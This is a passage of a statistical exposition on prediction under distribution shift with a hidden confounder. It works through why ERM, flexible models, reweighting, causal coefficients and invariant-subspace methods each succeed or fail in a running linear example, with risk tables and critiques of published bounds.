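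Such exceptions are rare in a mathematical sense. The values of γ that produce no shift form a subspace with fewer dimensions than the space of all possible γ, so a γ chosen at random would almost certainly produce a shift. With a single confounder, the only exception is γ = 0. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues remark that the best linear model shifts "as long as the environment changes", which is a little too strong when there are several confounders. Exceptions may be less rare in practice, because γ is not chosen at random and a variable that affects the inputs may well have no direct effect on the outcome.

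Assuming orthonormal columns and equal noise variances mainly makes the formula easier to read. A similar argument works if the columns of Δ are linearly independent and the noise has any invertible covariance matrix.

### Why more source data does not help

In the running example, the standard error of the estimated source slope falls from about 0.12 with 100 cases to 0.012 with 10,000. The larger sample narrows the interval to roughly 1.98 to 2.02 but brings it no closer to the direct effect of 1 or the best target slope of 2.8.

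Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, prove a related result for linear models with confounded covariates and several training environments. Even with infinite data, ERM does not recover the target predictor, which uses only the causes of the outcome, unless the proportions of the environments happen to make the biases cancel exactly.

They also tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell whether a digit was five or higher. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random and coloured each image red or green according to whether its label had been flipped. The flip was a confounder because it affected both the label and the colour. The colour indicated the flip correctly in 90 and 80 per cent of cases in the two training environments, but in only 10 per cent in the test environment. ERM had an error rate of about 70 per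 cent on the test images, worse than guessing, at every sample size from 1,000 to 60,000.

This is a harsher shift than the one in the linear model. Flips were equally common in all three environments, so Λ_e stayed fixed, but the way the colour depended on them, Δ, changed. The experiment supports the claim about sample size, but it is a poor guide to how much damage a change in the confounder's distribution alone would do.

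### Why a more flexible model does not help

A straight line might seem to be the problem. But the best predictor of any form, under squared loss, is the conditional mean

E_e[Y | X] = βX + γE_e[H | X].

In the running example, all the variables are normal with mean zero, so the best guess at H is proportional to X. The conditional mean is 2X in the source and 2.8X in the target. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues note that the same holds for several covariates if H, Z and W are jointly normal and H has mean zero. A neural network with enough source data would learn the same line as least squares.

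With other distributions, a flexible model can predict better than the line in the source, but what it learns is still specific to the source. Suppose H is −1 or 1 with equal probability in the source, and −3 or 3 with equal probability in the target. The second moments are still 1 and 9, so the least-squares slopes are still 2 and 2.8. But the best guess at H is now a curve, tanh(X) in the source and 3 tanh(3X) in the target, where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. At X = 3, a typical value in the target, the best flexible model from the source predicts 5, the source line predicts 6, and the correct target prediction is 9. The flexible model does worse than the line at this point because its estimate of H never exceeds 1, a limit that holds only in the source.

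### Why reweighting does not help

The covariate-shift weights P_T(x)/P_S(x), which left the wrong rule in place in the trust example, come from Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). They are meant for a misspecified model, one that cannot represent the true relation. If the true relation is a curve and the model is a line, the weights make the line fit best where the target cases lie. Shimodaira also showed that unweighted fitting works better in large samples when the model is correctly specified.

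In the running example, the relation between X and Y in the source is exactly a line with slope 2, so there is nothing for the weights to correct. For any weight w(X) with finite weighted averages, the fitted slope is

E_S[w(X)XY] / E_S[w(X)X²] = E_S[w(X)X · 2X] / E_S[w(X)X²] = 2.

The weights make the estimate less precise. The density ratio here is about 0.45 × exp(0.2x²), which is 0.45 at x = 0, 2.7 at x = 3 and 66 at x = 5. A few extreme source cases can therefore dominate the fit.

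Two recent papers address this loss of precision. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes raising the ratio to a power, which can bring the weights closer to one but weakens the correction. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops estimates for ratios with no upper limit, like this one. Both assume that the distribution of Y given X is the same in the source and the target. Without that assumption, the slope stays at 2 even if the ratio is known exactly.

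As in the trust example, weights based on H would work, and here they would raise the slope to 2.8, but only an analyst who had recorded H could compute them.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, study what happens when the weights omit such a variable. In their setting, the unobserved variables include characteristics of the people who wrote or labelled a text, and information lost when a model converts the text into numbers. Weighting on what the model can observe corrects only part of the shift, so an estimate of target performance based on those weights can be too optimistic.

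They derive a bound on the resulting bias that depends on how much the unobserved variables add to predictions of the model's loss, how much they add to the density ratio, and how closely the two additions are correlated. If either addition is zero, so is the bias. In the running example, this happens when γ = 0, because H then adds nothing to predictions of the loss once X is known, and when τ² = 0, because H then adds nothing to the density ratio.

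An analyst cannot learn these quantities from the data and has to judge plausible values by comparison with observed variables. The bound also depends on the average squared density ratio, which is infinite in the running example, so the bound places no finite limit on the bias there.

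## How much error the source-trained model makes in the target

In the running example, least squares learns a slope of 2 from the source, while the best slope in the target is 2.8. The prediction error caused by this difference grows as X moves away from zero.

### Excess risk

For any coefficients b in environment e, the prediction error splits into two parts:

Y − bX = (Y − b_eX) + (b_e − b)X.

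The first part is the error of the best linear predictor in e. Its product with X averages to zero, which is the condition that determined b_e in the first place. Squaring and averaging therefore leaves no cross term:

R_e(b) = R_e(b_e) + (b − b_e)ᵀΣ_e(b − b_e).

R_e(b_e) is the lowest risk that any linear predictor can have in e, and the second term is the excess risk of b. For the source-trained model in the target, the excess is

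(b_S − b_T)ᵀΣ_T(b_S − b_T),

which Dharmakeerthi and colleagues use to compare predictors in the target. With one covariate, it is the squared difference between the two slopes, multiplied by the target's second moment of X.

In the running example, this comes to (2 − 2.8)² × 10 = 6.4. To find the whole risk, substitute X = H + W into Y = X + 2H + ε. The error of a slope b is then

Y − bX = (3 − b)H + (1 − b)W + ε,

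and its risk is R_e(b) = (3 − b)²λ_e + (1 − b)² + 1.

The ERM slope of 2 has a risk of 3 in the source and 11 in the target, a rise of 8. The best slope for the target has a risk of 4.6 there, so no linear predictor could avoid 1.6 of the rise. That part occurs because H varies more in the target and knowing X leaves more uncertainty about H. Anyone who knew the best target slope could avoid the remaining 6.4.

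Concept shift determines the difference between the slopes, and covariate shift magnifies the effect of that difference. If the best slope had moved to 2.8 while the second moment of X stayed at 2, the excess would have been 0.8² × 2 = 1.28. If the second moment had risen to 10 while the best slope stayed at 2, the excess would have been zero.

Extrapolation increases the error because the excess squared error at a given x is (0.8x)², which is 0.64 at x = 1 and 23 at x = 6. About 85 per cent of the total excess comes from target cases where X is more than two source standard deviations from zero. These cases make up 37 per cent of the target but about 5 per cent of the source.

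With several covariates, a difference between coefficients causes little error if it lies in directions where the target covariates hardly vary. This does not happen in the linear model when the confounder varies more in the target. The difference b_T − b_S is Δ times a vector, so it lies in the directions through which H enters the covariates, where the covariates have become more variable.

For one covariate, inserting the formula for the slope difference gives

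excess = γ²τ⁴(λ_T − λ_S)² / [(λ_S + τ²)²(λ_T + τ²)].

The table applies this to targets with different amounts of confounder variation, keeping λ_S = 1.

| λ_T | Best slope | Second moment of X | ERM risk | Best possible risk | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.60 | 5 | 6 | 4.20 | 1.80 |
| 9 | 2.80 | 10 | 11 | 4.60 | 6.40 |
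| 99 | 2.98 | 100 | 101 | 4.96 | 96.04 |

The best slope stays below 3, so the ERM slope never differs from it by more than 1. But the ERM slope's excess risk grows without limit, roughly in proportion to λ_T, while the best possible risk stays below 5.

### Failure without extrapolation

Dharmakeerthi and colleagues focus on targets where the confounder varies more than in the source, because the model has to extrapolate there. But ERM also fails when the confounder varies less in the target. Suppose the analyst trains the model where λ = 9 and uses it where λ = 1. The range that contains about 95 per cent of target cases then also contains 63 per cent of source cases, so the training data include plenty of similar inputs.

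The trained slope is now 2.8. As in the trust example, the trained model's risk falls, here from 4.6 in the source to 4.28 in the target, but the best target slope, 2, has a risk of 3, so the excess risk is 1.28. Although the slopes differ by 0.8, as before, the excess is a fifth of what it was because the second moment of X in the target is 2 instead of 10.

### The gap between target and source risk

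Excess risk compares two predictors in one environment. Comparing one predictor in two environments gives another identity, Proposition 4 of Dharmakeerthi and colleagues. They prove it by expanding the second moments of X and Y, but there is a shorter route through the independent sources of variation. With several covariates, the prediction error is

Y − bX = (β − b)ᵀ(ΘZ + W) + vᵀH + ε, where v = Δᵀ(β − b) + γ.

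Z, W and ε have mean zero, are independent of H and have the same distributions in both environments. They therefore add the same amount to both risks, and only the term with H differs:

R_T(b) − R_S(b) = vᵀ(Λ_T − Λ_S)v.

If the columns of Δ are orthonormal, then γ = ΔᵀΔγ, so v = Δᵀ(β + Δγ − b). The second moments of the covariates differ by Σ_T − Σ_S = Δ(Λ_T − Λ_S)Δᵀ. Combining these gives

R_T(b) − R_S(b) = (b − (β + Δγ))ᵀ(Σ_T − Σ_S)(b − (β + Δγ)).

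This holds for every b and does not require normal distributions. The gap is zero at b = β + Δγ, however the confounder changes. In the one-covariate model, this constant-risk coefficient is β + γ.

In the running example, the constant-risk coefficient is 3 and the gap is (b − 3)² × 8.

| Slope b | Prediction error | Source risk | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct effect) | 2H + ε | 5 | 37 |
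| 2 (ERM) | H − W + ε | 3 | 11 |
| 3 (constant risk) | −2W + ε | 5 | 5 |

Predicting with a slope of 3 amounts to substituting X for H, which cancels the confounder out of the error but makes the prediction too sensitive to the noise W. Predicting with only the direct effect leaves out the information X carries about H, so the full 2H remains in the error and grows with the confounder.

A slope of 3 keeps the risk constant, but in the source that risk is 2 higher than ERM's, and it is still higher after a small shift. ERM has the lowest target risk of the three slopes when λ_T is between 1/3 and 3. The constant-risk coefficient is best above 3, and the direct effect is best only below 1/3, where the confounder has almost disappeared.

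The identity also explains why the error fell when the environments were reversed. If the confounder varies less in the target than in the source, the gap is negative for every slope except 3.

### A second target with the same covariates

The covariates can become more variable for a different reason. Suppose the distribution of H stays as it was in the source, with λ = 1, but something unrelated to H makes X vary more. For example, local conflicts or school reforms might have changed trust in some regions for reasons that had nothing to do with their urban past. The equations are then

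X = H + W + A

Y = X + 2H + ε,

where A is normal with mean zero and variance 8, and independent of everything else.

The second moment of X is 1 + 1 + 8 = 10, as in the first target. Because all the variables are normal with mean zero, X has the same distribution in both targets. But E[XY] is now 10 + 2 = 12, so the best slope is 1.2.

The best slope has changed even though the confounder's distribution has not. Most of the variation in X now comes from A, which makes X weaker evidence about H. The best guess at H is now 0.1X, compared with 0.5X in the source and 0.9X in the first target. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) study shifts of this kind in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* and point out that they can change both P(X) and P(Y given X) when there is hidden confounding.

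The risk of a slope b in the second target is 9(1 − b)² + (3 − b)² + 1. Subtracting the source risk leaves 8(b − 1)². This is a case of an identity that Kania and Wit (2022) prove in *Causal Regularization* for shifts that act only on the covariates. The identity has the same form as the one for confounder shifts and the same weight, the change in the second moments of X, but it is centred on the direct effect.

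| Slope b | Source | First target: H varies more | Second target: X varies more, independently of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct effect) | 5 | 37 | 5 |
| 1.2 (best in second target) | 4.28 | 30.2 | 4.6 |
| 2 (ERM) | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| 2.8 (best in first target) | 4.28 | 4.6 | 30.2 |
| 3 (constant risk when H shifts) | 5 | 5 | 37 |

The two target columns mirror each other because λ_S and τ² are equal in the example. Using the causal coefficient, which is the direct effect of 1, raises the risk from 11 to 37 in the first target and lowers it from 11 to 5 in the second.

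As with the two hypothetical Europes, source data and unlabelled target covariates are not enough to distinguish the two cases, and here a slope that works well in one target predicts very poorly in the other. More covariates do not remove the ambiguity, because adding independent variation in the directions of Δ can reproduce any increase in the second moments from the confounder. If H is not normal, the shape of the distribution of X may help distinguish the cases, but its second moments will not.

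The ERM slope lies between the best slopes for the two targets whenever γ is not zero and the second moment of X rises. A small change to the slope in either direction therefore improves predictions in one target and worsens them in the other. In this symmetrical example, ERM has the smallest worst-case risk over the two targets, and also the smallest average risk if they are equally likely. An analyst who knows only that the target is one of these two has no reason to abandon ERM.

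The size of the error is also uncertain. ERM happens to have a risk of 11 in both targets, but the source data also fit a model without confounding, in which Y equals 2X plus independent noise of variance 3. Under that model, the ERM slope would still be the best one in the target, and its risk would still be 3.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this for classifiers. If the classifier can be any function of the inputs, we can work out its target accuracy from the source distribution and the target inputs only if these, combined with the assumptions about the shift, uniquely determine P(Y given X) in the target. Estimating the accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best predictor.

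In one example, the inputs in each of two classes follow a bell curve, and the target mixes the two curves in different proportions from the source. This change could be pure covariate shift or pure label shift. Every classifier has different target errors under the two explanations, and the available data cannot distinguish them.

In the running example, a little information about the target outcomes would be enough to tell the two possible targets apart. The variance of Y is 11 in the source, 83 in the first target and 19 in the second, so it would be enough to know the spread of output among urban regions, even without knowing which region had which output. Twenty target cases with known X and Y would also be enough, because the estimated slope would have a standard error of about 0.15 and the two possible slopes differ by 1.6.

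With outcomes from both environments, we can also find the coefficient that has the same risk in each. In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) show that the difference between the two risks is quadratic in b for any pair of environments, whether or not a causal model generated them. With one covariate, the centre of the quadratic is the change in E[XY] divided by the change in E[X²], which is (28 − 4)/8 = 3 for the first target and (12 − 4)/8 = 1 for the second.

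The same calculation therefore returns the direct effect in one case and the constant-risk coefficient in the other. Berarducci and colleagues give conditions under which the answer is causal. One condition is that the average product of X and the causal residual, Y − βX, is the same in both environments. In the running example, this average is 2λ, which rises from 2 to 18 in the first target but stays at 2 in the second.

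### The minimax argument for causal coefficients

The argument for predicting with causal coefficients is that they are minimax, meaning no other predictor has a lower worst-case risk over a set of possible environments. The argument is valid, but its premises hold for the second target and not the first.

Let ξ = γH + ε stand for everything that affects Y apart from X, so that Y = βX + ξ. With one covariate, the risk of b is

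R_e(b) = (β − b)²E_e[X²] + 2(β − b)E_e[Xξ] + E_e[ξ²].

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) uses a decomposition of this kind that also covers nonlinear functions of X.

The first assumption is that the same equation produces Y in every environment, so β and γ do not change. Both targets satisfy this assumption.

It also assumes that H and ε, and therefore ξ, have the same distribution everywhere. If b = β, the first two terms of the risk are zero and only E[ξ²] remains, so the direct effect has the same risk in every environment. In the running example, that risk is 4 × 1 + 1 = 5.

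The direct effect β has the same risk in every environment, but its worst-case risk is the smallest only if the possible environments include changes to X severe enough to penalise every other coefficient. Christiansen and colleagues give two sufficient conditions. One is that at least one environment breaks the link between X and H, for example by setting X at random. The middle term is then zero for every b, so no coefficient can have a worst-case risk below E[ξ²], the risk of β. The other is that the variation in X can grow without limit in every direction. The first term then eventually outgrows the middle one, so any coefficient other than β has an unbounded worst-case risk.

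Finally, the analyst has to know β and care about the worst case. The analyst cannot learn β from source data alone here. Christiansen and colleagues give the linear model with normal variables and a single covariate as a case where the observed distribution does not identify the causal function. β would have to come from elsewhere, such as an experiment.

The first target violates the assumption that ξ has the same distribution everywhere. The equation for Y is unchanged, but E[ξ²], which is the risk of predicting with the direct effect, rises from 4 × 1 + 1 = 5 to 4 × 9 + 1 = 37. An analyst who ran a perfect experiment on trust, found its effect to be exactly 1 and used that number to predict output in the first target would have more than three times the risk of plain least squares. A stable causal mechanism guarantees stable errors only if the causes left out of the prediction also keep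 their distribution.

Researchers state this restriction, though it is easy to overlook. Christiansen and colleagues exclude changes to the equations for Y and H, and Kostin and colleagues rule out shifts that act on the outcome or a hidden confounder. Kania and Wit assume that the noise has the same distribution in every environment and that no shift acts directly on the outcome.

A common summary of the result is that causal coefficients are optimal under all interventions on variables other than Y. This summary is safe to use if the model includes all the direct causes of Y. If one is hidden, the proof does not cover changes in that cause, although the summary seems to include them.

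An earlier version of the theorem, in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015), avoids the ambiguity by directly assuming that the distribution of Y given some subset of the covariates is the same in the test environment as in training. The paper proves that predicting from that subset is minimax over all such environments, and stresses that the assumption is strong and cannot be tested on training data. In the first target, no subset satisfies the assumption. X fails because the best slope changes from 2 to 2.8, and the empty set fails because the variance of Y changes.

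*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with almost the same equations as the running example, including a direct effect of 1 and a confounding strength of 2. In it, the mean of the hidden confounder shifts by varying amounts. Predicting with the direct effect gives a larger error than least squares at every size of shift, including extreme ones.

*Worst-risk minimization in generalized structural equation models* (Kennerberg and Wit, 2023) relaxes the restriction by also letting shifts act on the outcome. This covers the first target, because adding A to the confounder changes the observed variables in the same way as adding A to the equation for X and 2A to the equation for Y. As shifts in these proportions grow stronger, the worst-case solution approaches 3.

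Even when only X shifts, the direct effect is the best choice only if the shift is large enough. If the added variation has variance a, the risk is 3 + a for the ERM slope and 5 for the direct effect, so ERM is better when a is below 2. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example in which X shifts by 1.8 units. Least squares has a slope of about 1.67 and a risk of about 4.7, compared with 5 for the direct effect, and a slope between the two has a lower risk than either. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues also describe causal regression as "overly conservative" when interventions are not diverse or strong enough.

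Kostin and colleagues derive the best slope when a has a known upper limit M. In the running example, this slope is 1 + 2/(2 + M), which falls from the ERM slope of 2 at M = 0 to 1.2 at M = 8 and approaches the direct effect as M grows. Choosing a slope this way requires a reliable limit, because a slope of 1.2 has a lower risk than the direct effect when a is below 18 but a higher risk beyond that. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a minimax predictor can do worse than the causal function if the real shifts fall outside the set it was designed for.

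The same reasoning supports a different slope when the confounder shifts. If λ can grow without limit and nothing else changes, every slope except 3 has unbounded worst-case risk. If λ is known to be at most 9, the minimax slope is 2.8. If both the confounder and the independent variation in X can grow without limit, no slope has bounded risk, because the first shift requires a slope of 3 and the second requires a slope of 1.

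With several covariates, this conflict arises only in the directions through which H enters. Under the orthonormality assumption, the direct effect β, the source solution b_S and the constant-risk coefficient β + Δγ differ only in those directions. Adding independent variation in any other direction, such as by changing the stable latent source Z, therefore doesn't change the risk of any of the three.

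## Whether using only unaffected covariates does better

The confounder makes the coefficients unstable only in the directions through which it enters the covariates. An analyst could therefore predict from the other directions alone, which loses some information but keeps the coefficients correct. This lowers the error in the target for some combinations of the direct effect and the confounding, but not for others.

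### The invariant subspace

Let us add a second covariate to the running example. X₁ is the trust score, as before, and X₂ measures institutions, which depend on the stable latent source Z but not on the confounder:

X₁ = H + W₁

X₂ = Z + W₂

Y = X₁ + X₂ + 2H + ε.

If the analyst uses only X₂, its best slope is its direct effect, 1, in both environments, because the rest of the equation for Y (X₁ + 2H + ε) is independent of X₂.

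In general, a weighted sum uᵀX of the covariates contains no H if Δᵀu = 0. The weight vectors u with this property form the invariant subspace. A weighted sum can be free of H even if every covariate contains it. For example, if large towns raised trust and schooling scores by the same amount, the difference between the two scores would be free of H.

Proposition 2 of Dharmakeerthi and colleagues states the result for the columns of Θ, the directions through which Z enters. It keeps the earlier premises about zero means, equal noise variances and orthonormal columns. A predictor restricted to these directions has the form b = Θa, and least squares in environment e gives

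a_e = (ΘᵀΣ_eΘ)⁻¹ΘᵀE_e[XY].

The derivation of the least-squares coefficient showed that E_e[XY] = Σ_eβ + ΔΛ_eγ. Multiplying by Θᵀ removes the second term, and γ with it, because ΘᵀΔ = 0. For the same reason, ΘᵀΣ_e = (E[ZZᵀ] + τ²I)Θᵀ, which does not contain Λ_e. The matrix E[ZZᵀ] + τ²I then cancels, leaving

a_e = Θᵀβ.

The best restricted predictor is therefore b = ΘΘᵀβ in every environment, whatever γ is.

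Let Z have k components and H have r. If k + r = d, the columns of Θ span the whole invariant subspace. If k + r is smaller, some directions contain only the noise W, and the same argument applies to them. The result applies only to slopes. In the example, raising the mean of H by one unit raises the best intercept for a predictor based on X₂ by 3.

### Three kinds of stability

A predictor can be called "stable" because refitting it in the target would give the same coefficients, or because its risk is the same in both environments. Researchers often also expect a stable predictor to equal the direct effect. In the example, each of these three properties belongs to a different predictor. All the predictors in the table give X₂ a weight of 1.

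| Predictor | Weight on X₁ | Property | Source risk | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted to X₂ | 0 | Same best coefficients in both environments | 11 | 83 |
| Constant-risk | 3 | Same risk in both environments | 5 | 5 |
| Direct effect | 1 | Equal to the causal coefficients | 5 | 37 |
| ERM | 2 | None of these | 3 | 11 |

The restricted predictor has the most stable coefficients and the least stable risk. The earlier identity for the gap between target and source risk explains why. Any b in the invariant subspace satisfies Δᵀb = 0, so its gap is

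(Δᵀβ + γ)ᵀ(Λ_T − Λ_S)(Δᵀβ + γ),

which is 3² × 8 = 72 here. Δᵀβ + γ is the total effect of H on Y, through the covariates and directly. A predictor that ignores the confounded directions leaves all of this effect in its error.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls a predictor "invariant-risk" if its risk is equal across environments, and "minimal" if it has the lowest risk of all such predictors. In the example, every predictor with a weight of 3 on X₁ has equal risk across environments, whatever its weight on X₂, and the minimal one is the constant-risk predictor in the table. Under further conditions, the minimal invariant-risk predictor is also the causal one, but those conditions cannot hold here because the causal weight is 1.

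*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) defines a stricter version of the first property: a set of covariates is invariant if the whole distribution of Y given those covariates is the same in every environment. X₂ fails this test because the variance of Y around its mean given X₂ rises from 11 to 83, although the mean itself does not change. The risk can change even for an invariant set, because the covariates may move to values where the outcome is noisier.

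The restricted predictor ΘΘᵀβ equals the direct effect only if β has no component in the confounded directions. In the example, its coefficient on X₂ is correct, but its coefficient on X₁ is 0 instead of 1.

Invariance does not single out the direct causes in other models either. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that adding covariates to the direct causes leaves the set invariant, as long as no added covariate is a descendant of the outcome Y. The direct causes are at best the smallest invariant set, and a larger one can predict better. Kühne and colleagues study the "stable blanket", which consists of the direct causes, the effects of Y that the shift does not reach, and the other causes of those effects. If no shift acts on Y itself, predicting from the stable blanket never has a higher risk than predicting from the direct causes alone.

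### When the restriction beats ERM

Proposition 3 of Dharmakeerthi and colleagues gives the exact condition for the restricted predictor to have a lower target risk than ERM, assuming k + r = d. Let C_e = (Λ_e + τ²I)⁻¹Λ_e. For a single confounder, this is the share c_e = λ_e/(λ_e + τ²) from the slope formula. The restricted predictor wins if and only if

(Δᵀβ + C_Tγ)ᵀM(Δᵀβ + C_Tγ) < gᵀMg, where g = (C_T − C_S)γ and M = Λ_T + τ²I.

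The left side is the restricted predictor's excess risk in the target, and the right side is ERM's, which comes from the concept shift g. The best target coefficients in the confounded directions are Δᵀβ + C_Tγ, and the restriction sets them all to zero. M is the second moment of the target covariates in those directions, so it weights both errors equally.

With one confounder, and β now standing for the direct effect of X₁ alone, the condition becomes

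|β + c_Tγ| < |c_T − c_S| · |γ|.

In the running example, c_S = 0.5 and c_T = 0.9, so β/γ must lie between −1.3 and −0.5 for the restricted predictor to do better. The direct effect and the confounding must have opposite signs so that they partly cancel, because the restricted predictor leaves their sum, β + γ, in its error for every unit of H.

Suppose β = −1.8 and γ = 2. A unit of H then raises Y by only 0.2 in total. The source slope on X₁ is −0.8, and the best target slope is −1.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 0, so the best linear predictor for the target leaves X₁ out. Its target risk is 4.6, compared with 11 for ERM, but its source risk is higher, at 4.28 compared with 3.

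In the original example, with β = 1 and γ = 2, the ratio is 0.5, far outside the range. Using only the unaffected covariates raises the target risk from 11 to 83.

Leaving out X₁ replaces its source slope with zero. This helps only if the best target slope is closer to zero than to the source slope. When the confounder varies more in the target, the best slope moves in the direction of γ, so it can move closer to zero only if the source slope and γ have opposite signs. If large towns raised both trust and prosperity, and prosperity rises with trust in the rural data, an analyst using this one-confounder model should keep trust in the predictor. Real data need not follow this simple model, and on Tabellini's data, Dharmakeerthi and colleagues found that favouring stable directions improved predictions for urban regions.

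The restriction also fails when X₁ has no direct effect. With β = 0, the source slope is 0.5γ and the best target slope is 0.9γ, so the best slope moves further from zero. For γ = 2, the target risk is 37 with the restriction and 11 without it. When β = 0 and a single confounder varies more in the target than in the source, the restriction gives a higher target risk for any λ_S and τ², except that the two risks are equal if λ_S = 0.

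This is the case in which the restricted predictor exactly equals the direct effect. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues say that here the restricted predictor does better once the environment shift is large enough. With one confounder, that is true only if the confounder varies less in the target, with c_T below half of c_S. Their later results assume that the confounder varies more in the target.

Exceptions can occur when there are several correlated confounders. Let H₁ be the size of a region's towns and H₂ the extent of its mining, each with a second moment of 1 and an average product of 0.5. Suppose that X₁ = H₁ + W₁, X₂ = H₂ + W₂ and Y = H₁ + ε, with all noise variances equal to 1. ERM gives X₂ a weight of 0.13 because mining is correlated with town size. If the second moment of mining then rises above 31 and nothing else changes, this small weight adds so much error that ERM does worse than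 ignoring both covariates.

A larger shift does not generally make the restriction to unaffected covariates better than ERM. Even as λ_T grows without limit, the range of β/γ in which the restriction does better widens only to between −1.5 and −0.5. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy model with no hidden confounder in which a large shift does help. Two covariates cause Y, two others are effects of Y, and all of them except one effect shift by t units. The invariant predictor, which leaves out the shifted effect, has a risk of 1/2 at every t, while ERM has a risk of 1/3 + t²/9. ERM is therefore better for t below about 1.22 and worse beyond that. The invariant predictor benefits from large shifts in this model because its risk is constant, whereas in the confounder model its risk also rises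 with λ_T unless β + γ = 0.

Affected covariates can also be useful in every environment when unaffected ones are useless. In an example by Kühne and colleagues, Y is a fair coin toss. X₁ equals Y when X₂ = 0 and differs from Y with probability p < 1/2 when X₂ = 1. The mechanism that produces X₂ differs between environments, which affects both covariates. The stable-blanket predictor therefore ignores them, always predicts 1/2 and has a squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses both has a squared error of at most p(1 − p) in every environment, or 0.09 when p = 0.1.

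The source data determine the slope β + c_Sγ but not the ratio β/γ, so they cannot show whether the condition in Proposition 3 holds. A few target outcomes can be enough to choose between two candidate predictors. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number needed for a reliable choice is of the order of one divided by the difference in the predictors' target risks, once there are enough cases relative to the number of covariates. No algorithm can do substantially better, so target outcomes are most useful when one predictor is much worse than the other.

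### Searching for the subspace

Nobody observes Z or H, so the analyst has to find the invariant subspace from labelled source data and unlabelled target covariates. If only H shifts, then Σ_T − Σ_S = Δ(Λ_T − Λ_S)Δᵀ, as before, so the second moments of the covariates differ only in the confounded directions. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues use this to penalise directions that change. They choose a d × ℓ matrix V with orthonormal columns and a list of ℓ coefficients a, and predict with b = Va. The pair minimises

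R_S(Va) + ν‖a‖² + (η/2)‖Vᵀ(Σ_T − Σ_S)V‖²,

where the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. The source risk rewards accurate prediction, the ridge penalty ν‖a‖² keeps the coefficients small, and the last term penalises any difference between the source and target second moments of VᵀX. A large η therefore pushes V away from the confounded directions.

For a fixed V, the best a is the closed-form solution of ridge regression on VᵀX, so the algorithm only has to search over V. Each step moves V in a direction that lowers the objective, with a step size chosen by line search, and makes its columns orthonormal again. Because the problem is not convex, the search may stop at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, other than the global minimum.

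The objective comes from an upper bound on the target risk, Proposition 5. Write D = Σ_T − Σ_S, and assume that the confounder varies more in the target in every direction, meaning that Λ_T − Λ_S is positive definite. Then for any positive numbers p and q,

R_T(Va) ≤ R_S(Va) + (1 + p)(q/2)‖a‖⁴ + ((1 + p)/(2q))‖VᵀDV‖² + (1 + 1/p)(β + Δγ)ᵀD(β + Δγ).

The proof starts from the gap identity, in which the gap is the squared distance between b and β + Δγ, weighted by D. A standard inequality splits this into a term in b alone and a term in β + Δγ alone. The second term is unknown but does not depend on the predictor, so the method leaves it out. The method also replaces the fourth power of ‖a‖ with a square.

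The bound can rank predictors in the wrong order. In the running example with X₁ as the only covariate, the true target risk is 11 for the ERM slope of 2 and 83 for a slope of 0. But even with the best choice of p and q, the bound is 203 for ERM, while for the zero slope it can be made arbitrarily close to 83. The inequality discards the sign of the constant-risk coefficient, so the bound must also cover a value of −3 when the true value is 3. Minimising the bound therefore protects against confounding in the least favourable direction, which may not be the actual direction.

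An older method, domain invariant projection, matches the covariates of two environments. Chen and Bühlmann prove that, in linear models, it has low target error if the outcome causes the covariates and the shift does not act on the outcome. It fails to beat source-only training if the covariates cause the outcome or if the outcome's own distribution is perturbed. Both conditions hold in the confounder model, where X affects Y and H affects Y directly, so matching covariates alone gives no reason to expect better predictions.

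### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 of Dharmakeerthi and colleagues concerns the angle between the learned subspace and the confounded directions. Let ρ be the largest cosine between a direction in V and a direction in the span of Δ, so that ρ = 0 means the two are fully separate. At any stationary point that satisfies the premises,

ρ⁶ ≤ constant/(νη²).

For a fixed ν, the bound on ρ scales as η^(−1/3), so halving the bound requires an eightfold increase in η. The constant contains the inverse fourth power of the smallest change in the confounder's second moment, so the bound is weak when some component of H barely shifts.

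The theorem keeps the assumptions about means and noise but allows Θ and Δ to overlap. It also requires the columns of Δ to be orthonormal and Λ_T − Λ_S to be positive definite. The paper states the second condition for Σ_T − Σ_S instead, which would leave no invariant directions, but the proof uses only the condition on Λ_T − Λ_S.

A further premise is that no confounded direction lies entirely within V. Any subspace with more than d − r dimensions, where r is the number of confounders, contains such a direction, so the dimension ℓ of V can be at most d − r. The analyst has to choose ℓ without knowing r.

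Theorem 2 turns the angle into a bound on the risk gap. For any p > 0, the learned predictor satisfies

R_T − R_S ≤ (1 + p)(β + Δγ)ᵀD(β + Δγ) + constant/(ν^(4/3)η^(2/3)).

An eightfold increase in η cuts the last term to a quarter. A smaller p tightens the first term but raises the constant in the last one.

No choice of η removes the first term. Apart from the factor 1 + p, this term equals the gap of every predictor in the invariant subspace, which is 72 in the running example and 0.32 in the example with β = −1.8. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues describe the result as "a nearly ideal gap between target and source risk", but "ideal" here means the smallest gap possible using only unaffected directions, and ERM's gap in the running example is only 8. The theorem also bounds only the difference between the risks, not the target risk. Raising η usually raises the source risk, so the target risk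 can increase while the bound on the gap decreases.

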